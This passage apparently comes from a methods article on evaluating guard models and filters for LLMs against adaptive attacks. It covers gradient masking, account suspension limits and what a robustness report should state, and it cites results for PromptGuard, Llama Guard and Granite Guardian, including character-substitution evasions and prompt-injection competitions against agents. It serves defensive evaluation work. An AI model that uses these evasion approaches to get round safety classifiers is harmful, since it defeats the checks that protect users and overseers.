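Masking still has some value if it makes an attack take more attempts. Suppose a service suspends an account after 20 blocked responses. An attack that needs 1,000 blocked attempts uses up 50 accounts, and one that needs 10,000 uses up 500, which many attackers wouldn't bother with and the service might notice. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, but argue that a defence isn't secure in the way encryption is if a group of GPUs can overcome it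 in a day. An attacker who finds a reusable evasion also has to search only once.

Evaluators should therefore report the extra effort that masking adds to an attack as a measure such as the median number of queries per evasion, not as a lower failure rate. A guard that fails on 70 of 100 responses after 10,000 queries each takes more work to attack than one that fails on 70 after 100 queries each, but its worst-case failure rate is no lower.

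### What an evaluation should report

A reader who sees only "5% attack success" can't tell whether the guard is robust, the attack weak or the judge wrong. These details make the number interpretable:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the attacker had weights, scores or only verdicts, and whether he edited responses directly or went through a chatbot |
| Attacks | Every attack tried, how it was adapted to the guard, its own result and the combined result |
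| Compute | Steps, queries and time per response |
| Masking tests | Which tests the evaluator ran and what they showed, including any that failed |
| Repeated tries | How many tries count towards one success, and how often a successful text passes again |
| Judge | Which model judged harm, how it differs from the guard, and how many successes people confirmed |
| False positives | The share of harmless texts blocked at the same threshold, in plain and altered form |

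Compute matters because some attacks use far more of it than others. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a common gradient-guided token search takes 256,000 forward passes per prompt with its default settings. At Llama Guard's 0.71 seconds per verdict, running them one after another would take about 50 hours, so an evaluator who stops after an hour has run 2% of the attack.

The number of tries can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark in which an attacking model can watch an AI agent's responses and change its approach from round to round. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. Reporting only this figure would leave out the adaptation that the benchmark is designed to test.

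Success per attempt is a poor substitute for success per target. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded against agents protected by PromptGuard, depending on the agent's model, compared with 0.6% to 9.3% without the filter. The rate was higher with the filter for five of the six models. This probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted a text that already worked, rather than any help the filter gave attackers.

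Robustness results need a false-positive rate because a guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. That rate should cover altered harmless texts as well as unaltered ones. When Bassani and Sanchez replaced letters with similar-looking characters, the Granite Guardian models missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts but also flagged at least 92% of safe prompts altered in the same way.

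Evaluators should also report the guard's exact set-up. Young found that one guard's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instruction template around the prompt. Two other guards answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases, so evaluators also have to state how they count outputs without a verdict.

For the hypothetical guard diagnosed earlier, the headline figure would be the combined adversarial accuracy of at most 29%. The report should include the 95% from the first iterative gradient attack only as the result of a failed test, and give saturation as the reason it failed.
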